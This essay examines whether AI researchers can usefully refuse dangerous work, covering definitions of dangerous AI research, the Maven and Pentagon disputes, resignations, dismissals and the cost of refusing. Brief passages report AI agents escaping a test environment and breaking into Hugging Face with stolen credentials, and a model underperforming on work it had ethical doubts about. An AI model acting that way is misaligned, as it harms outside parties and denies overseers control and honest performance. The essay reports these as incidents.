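Anthropic's policy also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who can develop a new weapon of this kind. Such a model would undermine scientists' refusal too, because a weapons programme that couldn't recruit enough scientists could use the model instead.

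A researcher who trains a model specifically to design deadly germs knows what she is doing. But general-purpose models can acquire dangerous abilities without anyone aiming for them. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers had already built a new model when the company tested it and announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", the highest level in its safety policy.

Defenders may also need to make a dangerous model on purpose. Before OpenAI released a downloadable model in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to learn what an attacker might achieve with it. This was similar to threat assessment in biodefence. Computer security routinely faces the same problem, because people who want to repair a flaw and people who want to exploit it both have to find it first.

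### Superintelligence

In October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, later counted almost 65,000 signatures. An accompanying paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

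The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence differently, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system might be able to do that while being worse than people at some other tasks. Nobody could safely test for that ability directly, either. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice it again relies on compute.

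A researcher can more easily tell whether her employer aims to build superintelligence than whether her own project involves it. Many leading companies openly say they want to build it, and she could refuse to work for them. As with the Star Wars pledge, colleagues could check whether she had kept her word. But such a refusal would also rule out safety research at those companies, and a company could escape the boycott by describing its goal differently.

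### How the definitions compare

| Work to refuse | Definition | Recognisable beforehand? | Separate from permitted work? | Would colleagues agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (US directive) | Usually, but not for components | Partly; civilian drones use similar software | On hunting people, perhaps; not on missile defence |
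| Training above a threshold | More than 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Yes, by calculation | Yes for large runs; no for the research behind them | Only if they accept the same number |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress (Anthropic) | Not by one employee | No; ordinary coding tools contribute | On the extreme case |
| Models that help attackers | Significantly help people with basic training to make and use catastrophic weapons (Anthropic) | Yes if deliberate; otherwise only by testing | Partly; defenders do similar work | On deliberate help for attackers |
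| Superintelligence | Outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (*Statement on Superintelligence*) | As a declared goal, but not as a project | No | Many accept the goal of a ban, but not one definition |

### A researcher who makes training cheaper

Suppose Ana, an engineer at a leading AI company, thinks of a better way to order training data, which lets a model learn just as much using 4 per cent less compute. She can test it on a small model, far below any of the thresholds.

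Ana's method lets the company spend less on electricity, or spend as much as before and get a more capable model. She doesn't make that decision, and a company in a race will probably choose the more capable model. A hospital could also use her method to train a system that reads X-rays.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose AI systems or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". A 4 per cent saving is not dramatic, but 27 successive savings of that size would cut the compute needed to about a third (0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33). Ana is like one of Glover's bean-stealing bandits, who each take too little to matter alone but together do serious harm.

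In the conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen to a third every year. At that rate, if a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, it would take less than the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and someone could then build it without breaking the limit. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well as training, or keep lowering its limit.

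Some improvements are much larger than Ana's. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. But its inventors could hardly have recognised it beforehand as a step towards dangerous AI. They introduced it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

Ana could refuse to publish her method, or use it only for specialised systems like the one that reads X-rays. Neither would do much if her employer already had the method. She could also refuse all research on training general-purpose models. Her colleagues would understand that rule, but to follow it she would have to give up her job, and most of them would have to give up theirs. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Under a narrower rule they would give up less,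 but each person would have to judge whether an improvement was big enough to matter.

Under the draft treaty, researchers like Ana could take their questions to an international office. The office would classify restricted research as either prohibited or allowed under monitoring, and would update the boundary. A professional society could offer similar advice without a treaty.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

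Ana might move to safety research, but that could increase capability too. Safety researchers helped develop a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. The method was meant to help AI systems do what people want, but it also made language models much more useful, and OpenAI used it to create ChatGPT.

Biologists had a somewhat easier test, because they could ask, as Colonel Huxsoll did, whether the work aims to make a germ weaker or stronger. AI safety work can't be sorted that way, since a model that follows instructions reliably is usually better at harmful tasks too, unless its developers also teach it to refuse them.

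This matters for proposals to slow AI development by moving resources into safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In its example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 4 per cent on other research, including safety. The plan would change these shares to 19 and 11 per cent, with most of the rest going to customers. An auditor can measure how much compute a project uses, but would still have to decide which category the project belongs in. The company would have a reason to label as much of its work as possible as safety research.

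*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show why the distinction between safety and capability work matters. Among the fixed rules Gan tested, a company lost little by committing compute to safety before it knew how well the safety research would work, "unless safety work also advances capability". The model isn't evidence of how often real safety research does so. Some safety research, such as testing whether a company's monitors catch a misbehaving model, clearly advances capability less than other work. A researcher could prefer such projects without expecting the overlap between safety and capability work to disappear.

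### Is a vague line still useful?

People who doubt that dangerous AI work can be usefully defined have plenty of evidence. Many in the industry now favour "pacing" AI, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this means. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, under which a "critical" incident still had no settled definition four years later. Another approach would let companies continue if they could convince auditors that a model was safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects the auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements and to face heavy pressure to approve.

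Conscientious researchers will probably interpret a vague rule more strictly than ambitious ones will, and so refuse more work. That work may then pass to the people who worry least about it, as in Bernard Williams's story of George and the weapons laboratory.

Supporters of a line can reply that the BWC also relies on a test of purpose rather than a complete list of forbidden experiments, and leaves people to argue about difficult cases. Most rules leave some cases open to argument. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly forbids cars, and people can obey it while disagreeing about roller skates.

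Some cases in AI research are equally clear. An engineer would know if her manager asked her to let a model design and train its successor without human review, or if a customer wanted a model to help spread a disease. Scher and colleagues think it would help to "push dangerous AI research outside of accepted social norms", since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

The comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention is convincing for models that help attackers, because a hostile purpose makes the work wrong. It is much weaker for automated research and superintelligence, where a test based on purpose would permit nearly all of the work. The companies building these systems want to cure diseases and make money, but their critics fear that the companies will lose control of the systems anyway.

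A rule with unclear edges is also more dangerous in AI than in a park. After Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun by chance, Germany still had to decide to build a factory before it had a weapon. An AI company might reach full automation through hundreds of improvements like Ana's without ever making a comparable decision. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so they want to stop research well before it.

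One solution is to define the safe cases as well as the forbidden ones. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict legal liability for harm caused by AI that is "highly general, capable, and autonomous", but would exempt some systems, including models below a compute threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using compute as a first filter, combined with tests of what models can do. Researchers training small models could then ignore the rule, and others would need advice only about work that was neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden.

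A pledge could follow the same pattern. Signers could promise not to help anyone use AI for a mass attack, and not to let AI systems develop their successors without human review. They could also promise not to train models above a published compute limit until an agreed body had approved the safeguards. Most researchers could tell whether they were keeping these promises. But the promises wouldn't cover Ana's work, so AI could become much more capable without anyone breaking them.

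## What have AI researchers refused so far, and what came of it?

AI workers have had some success in opposing military contracts, where they could name the project they objected to. More than a thousand have signed letters about the race to build more capable models, and a few have resigned over it. The public record contains hardly any cases of people refusing a particular task while staying in their jobs.

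### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first but later decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. They also published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

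Nearly all of the 4,000 went on working for Google. The clearest refusal came from nine engineers in its cloud business. Bergen (2018) reported in Bloomberg's *Google Engineers Refused to Build Security Tool to Win Military Contracts* that they declined to build an "air gap", which would have kept a customer's data on physically separate computers. Google wanted the tool to compete for sensitive government work, but managers postponed it after the engineers refused. Nine people could delay the tool because Google had asked them to build it, whereas most of the 4,000 probably had no work on Maven to withhold.

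The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its Maven software from other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

### A boycott and a pledge

In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, organised the boycott. The researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with them until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He made that promise almost at once, and they called off the boycott within a week. The centre stayed open. KAIST may have given up nothing, since it said it had never planned such weapons.

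That July the Future of Life Institute published a pledge for the whole field. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons (quoted in Alex Turner's Substack post *Why I left Google DeepMind*). They included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind; Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers; and DeepMind itself. Signing required little sacrifice at the time, since Google had made much the same promise a month earlier.

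Google removed that promise from its website in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. The personal pledges its employees had signed still stood.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and its leaders refused to drop those limits by a late-February deadline. The Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court.

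This is probably the most costly refusal in AI so far, but the company's executives made it, not its researchers. Staff may have made it harder to reverse. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

Other companies quickly took Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI signed one too. Staff at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter asking their leaders to keep the same limits as Anthropic. At OpenAI, many employees objected to the deal, at least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

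### The campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop Google from signing. His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the most detailed account of an attempt to organise refusal inside an AI company. He judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but that ten people who were hard to replace, or Jeff Dean alone, might be enough.

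About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. Dean then publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that he used his influence to stop Google's own deal. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and Turner says nothing came of it.

He also looked for help outside the company. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was meeting in Paris that week. Stuart Russell, who chaired its steering committee, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to Turner, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage, and nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand for a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business. The association's leaders promised members a poll on the statement, but they held no poll and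 issued no statement. This is only Turner's side of the story, though he reports that the leaders gave him reasons, including that Anthropic had already made its position clear.

Google signed its deal with the Pentagon in late April. Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000, including some 20 directors and vice presidents. They wanted Google to reject all classified work, because they saw no other way to guarantee that it would not be involved in serious harm. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Its contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply.

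Turner resigned. In May, DeepMind's British staff voted to form a union, partly over military contracts, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. A Google director left in June and blamed the Pentagon deal, as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Dean had also left by early August. Turner wrote that Dean's departure honoured the 2018 pledge, but admitted that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon deal.

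Hassabis stayed and said that Google's principles hadn't changed. Turner thinks a signer in that position should explain himself, renounce the pledge or quit. Hassabis's statement is hard to accept because Google removed its weapons promise. It is less clear whether he has broken the pledge, because its wording doesn't settle whether building a general-purpose model counts as "supporting" a weapon that a customer might later make with it.

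Google risked less by giving way to its employees in 2018. This time its leaders had just watched the government punish Anthropic, and several competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists employees used to reach one another.

### A letter asking for a slower race

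On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that do AI research. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. The signers warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" this work.

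The letter's signatories didn't promise to refuse anything or ask their employers to stop, whereas the physicists who boycotted Star Wars had at least given up a source of money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so the letter wasn't simply workers putting pressure on their bosses. Workers and bosses were both asking the government to solve a problem that they thought no single company could. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

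The letter may still make refusal easier later because, like a public pledge, it lets a hesitant researcher see how many colleagues share the worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Researchers have been leaving AI companies with public warnings for several years. In February 2026, for instance, safety researchers quit both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. But when safety staff leave, the company loses people who were trying to make its models less dangerous, and it can still make them more capable.

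Jacob Coxon, by contrast, withdrew his skills from capability work instead of taking them to a competitor. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

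Two senior colleagues backed him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both men.

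This fear is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. Anthropic's staff hope to build superintelligence before someone more careless does. Coxon's complaint was that everyone in the race could reason this way. Hubinger and Marks have a better case for staying than Bernard Williams's George had for taking the weapons job, because they work on safety. But their example shows that a researcher can believe the work may end in human extinction and still stay at the company doing it.

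Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned in October. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that a single mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

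### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, also worked on the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Around 1 October OpenAI fired both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

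None of the three had refused work or resigned. They had been raising concerns and dealing with outsiders, which is closer to disclosure. Their accounts appear in Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and had not removed it when she asked.
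- Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They said the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to limit METR's access.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

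OpenAI has published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, if the three broke rules that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. The fear about METR has not come true so far. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. But a dismissal can frighten the remaining staff even if the company doesn't intend it to, and vague reasons make this worse because nobody knows exactly what to avoid.

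### Arguments over unreleased models

By November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. Some of these employees wanted to keep new models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

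Keeping a model inside the company would do little about some of these risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills more generally that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, while OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills reported a fierce argument but no refusals, and as far as outsiders know, the people who wanted training to stop were still at work.

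### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

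This was an attempt to stigmatise an employer, which AI researchers had rarely tried on this scale. The signers condemned Anthropic but didn't promise to refuse jobs there. They also can't all have had the same objection, a weakness that Salvador Luria's microbiologists would have recognised. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and may think Anthropic hypocritical without thinking its work dangerous.

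Investors don't seem to have been deterred. Anthropic's stock market debut that week broke records, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). Recruitment would be a better test of stigma, but it is too early to see an effect there.

### What researchers tell surveys

AI researchers' answers about military work depend a great deal on what they are asked. In 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that they were overwhelmingly against AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposed to other military uses, such as logistics. Physicists drew a similar distinction over the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"). Also in 2019, Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160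 American AI professionals. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020) found that only about a quarter had a negative view of working with the Defense Department.

Both surveys are old, and it is easier to oppose a kind of work in a questionnaire than to give up a salary over it. There is even less evidence about whether researchers would refuse capability work. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 738 machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. The figure was 10 per cent in a question about losing control of advanced AI. But nobody seems to have published a survey of whether researchers at the leading companies would refuse to train a more capable model, and under what conditions.

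### How much did staff pressure change?

| What changed | What staff or researchers did | Other likely causes | How much their pressure explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google left Project Maven (2018) | About 4,000 signed; several resigned | Bad publicity | Most of it |
| KAIST ruled out autonomous weapons (2018) | Outside researchers announced a boycott | KAIST denied planning any | The public promise, perhaps nothing more |
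| OpenAI agreed to renegotiate its Pentagon deal (2026) | Many objected; at least one resigned | Customers boycotted ChatGPT | Some of it |
| OpenAI's president cancelled a $25 million political donation (2026) | Staff criticised it and funded the other side | Growing public hostility to AI | Probably a lot |
| OpenAI backed state AI laws (2026) | Staff argued for regulation | Regulation looked inevitable | Some of it |
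| Amodei called for a slowdown (2026) | Over 1,000 signed; Coxon resigned | Hacking by AI agents; Amodei's existing views | Perhaps the timing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training (2026) | Over 1,000 signed | Hacking by AI agents | A little |

The best evidence that employees have influenced a company's leaders concerns lobbying. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many candidates who favour strict AI laws. In May employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs about it at a meeting that one of them described to Transformer as tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the fund. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July seven employees had given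 more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports tighter safety rules. Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in backing, so the employees' money mattered mainly as a public embarrassment.

Brockman then scrapped plans to give another $25 million. Lovely (2026) used internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* and credited the staff. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Employees told Curi they had helped bring this about. A company spokesperson said OpenAI's positions depended on what it saw in its own technology. Executives also had another motive, since they could shape the laws more easily by supporting them than by fighting them.

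Nobody had to stop work for any of this to happen. The researchers presumably had influence because they might have stopped, and the best of them are scarce and sought after by other companies.

It is harder to credit staff with the calls for a slowdown. Amodei had already signed the July letter, so Coxon's resignation can't have changed his mind, though it may have led him to act sooner. Altman backed Amodei's plan. President Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "HOAX". The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents were a more obvious cause of the pauses in training, since the companies had to investigate them whatever their employees thought.

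The pauses didn't last, either. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Training had started on 28 August, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter about pacing.

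## Could AI researchers' refusal hold without verification?

As far as outsiders know, no AI company has abandoned a training run because its researchers refused to work on it. Researchers might be able to force a company to abandon one, since they are in a stronger position than almost any weapons scientist has been. But they are also in a race, and a researcher who stops has no inspector to tell her whether others have stopped.

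### Scarce people in a few companies

The best AI researchers are in very short supply. Curi reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

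Nuclear warhead designers were scarce too, but they had few other places to do that work. AI researchers can move to a competitor, so their employers have to take a threat to leave seriously. Being able to move also makes their refusal less useful to the rest of the world, because a researcher who joins a competitor doesn't slow the field.

There are also few leading companies. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. In a ranking from 1 September 2026, reproduced in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People who wanted to stop work on the most capable models would therefore have to organise in only a handful of workplaces, whereas the organisers of the Star Wars boycott had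 to win over dozens of university departments.

AI researchers also know what they are building, often months before the public does. They see unreleased models, failed safety tests and plans for the next training run. Unlike Ken Alibek's colleagues, most can resign without fearing the police.

### How soon would others catch up?

The replaceability argument is harder to answer for AI companies than for most weapons programmes, because several rivals are already doing the same work. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how far behind the followers are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open model's score to the first public closed model that reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

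Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) found a wider gap in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

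The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind where the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind where they were private. The private tests are probably fairer, since developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident.

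If everyone at the leading closed companies stopped work tomorrow, somebody else would, on these figures, match today's public models in roughly three to ten months. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American atomic bomb. A lead of 93 days is barely longer than the 60-to-90-day wait Dario Amodei has proposed.

The lag is only a rough guide, though. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead may be longer. Followers also benefit from the leaders' work, for instance by training on the output of the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped, the followers would eventually run out of things to copy and might advance more slowly. But if the staff of just one company refused, its closed competitors could take its place much sooner than any open-weight developer could.

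Even within one company, work can move from a restricted project to another. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model. In the following week, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), it assigned 59.2 per cent fewer chips to Astra-class models and 17.2 per cent more to the others, in the training and experiments it analysed. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, which implies that the other models had already been using about three times as many chips as Astra and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. If researchers refused to work on one named model, their employer could probably move chips to other models in much the same way.

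### What refusing costs

Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as shares, which can make leaving very expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the dispute, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

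Dismissal can deter objections as effectively as a contract. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, argue that hardly anyone can prove retaliation in such a case. Employees may also conclude from the three dismissals at OpenAI that October that objecting is risky, whatever the real reasons for them were.

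High pay doesn't always keep people quiet. Someone who has already earned several million dollars can afford to resign on principle more easily than Bernard Williams's George could afford to turn down a job. But a company can spread its share awards over years, so that employees always have another one to wait for.

The people who resign anyway are likely to be the ones who worry most. If 20 people on a team of 100 regularly object to risky decisions and 10 of them resign, the team loses a tenth of its labour but half of its objectors. The company may then replace the 10 with people who have fewer doubts. This is a good argument against safety researchers resigning one at a time, though it is weaker for capability researchers like Jacob Coxon.

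### AI systems that do the research

Researchers who refuse withhold their labour, but AI companies are coming to depend less on human labour. Until June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher by usage was running up more than $600 a day in agent use at OpenAI's customer prices. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

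Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude "leads" about 26 per cent of AI research and development at Anthropic, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, adds that the share had been below 1 per cent in February and that no task was yet fully automatic. Anthropic drew up its list from about 15,000 tasks in internal records, then had Claude models study each one and grade how much of it AI was doing. The figure would be more convincing if people outside the company had done the grading.

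Hours of machine work are also a poor measure of progress, since an agent can spend all night on something useless. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had needed a person to step in at least once. In November the company reported that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

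For now, automation may even strengthen the position of researchers whom AI agents can't replace, because as agents take over routine work, progress depends more on the few people who can judge what to try next. But when a project needs fewer people, stopping it takes more refusals. A programme that has to fill ten posts from a pool of 30 specialists fails once 21 of them refuse. If agents let it manage with five people, 26 have to refuse, and if it needs only one, all 30 do.

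Companies may not always be able to rely on AI models either, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on work it had ethical doubts about.

### What could stand in for inspectors?

Many researchers would stop only if others did. Such a researcher can compare stopping with carrying on. Let *G* be the good that her refusal does if the others stop too, and *L* the harm it does if they don't and a less careful rival gets ahead. If *p* is the chance that the others stop, she should refuse when:

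*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the possible harm equals the possible good, she needs a better than even chance that the others will stop. If the harm is three times as large, she needs more than 75 per cent. (Someone who refuses as a matter of conscience, as Max Born did over poison gas, doesn't need this calculation.) Inspectors would give her evidence about whether the others will stop. Without inspectors, she has to get that evidence from other sources.

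California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators narrowed it through late amendments. An engineer who trains models might not qualify, and the act doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

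New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares their rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In August 2026, Congress was still considering proposals for federal whistleblower protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

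A whistleblower can reveal a falsified safety test, a concealed accident or a training run that breaks a company's promise, but not what a competitor is doing. She may also know less and less about her own employer, because employees will witness less of the research as AI agents do more of it. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity for further checks each week, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

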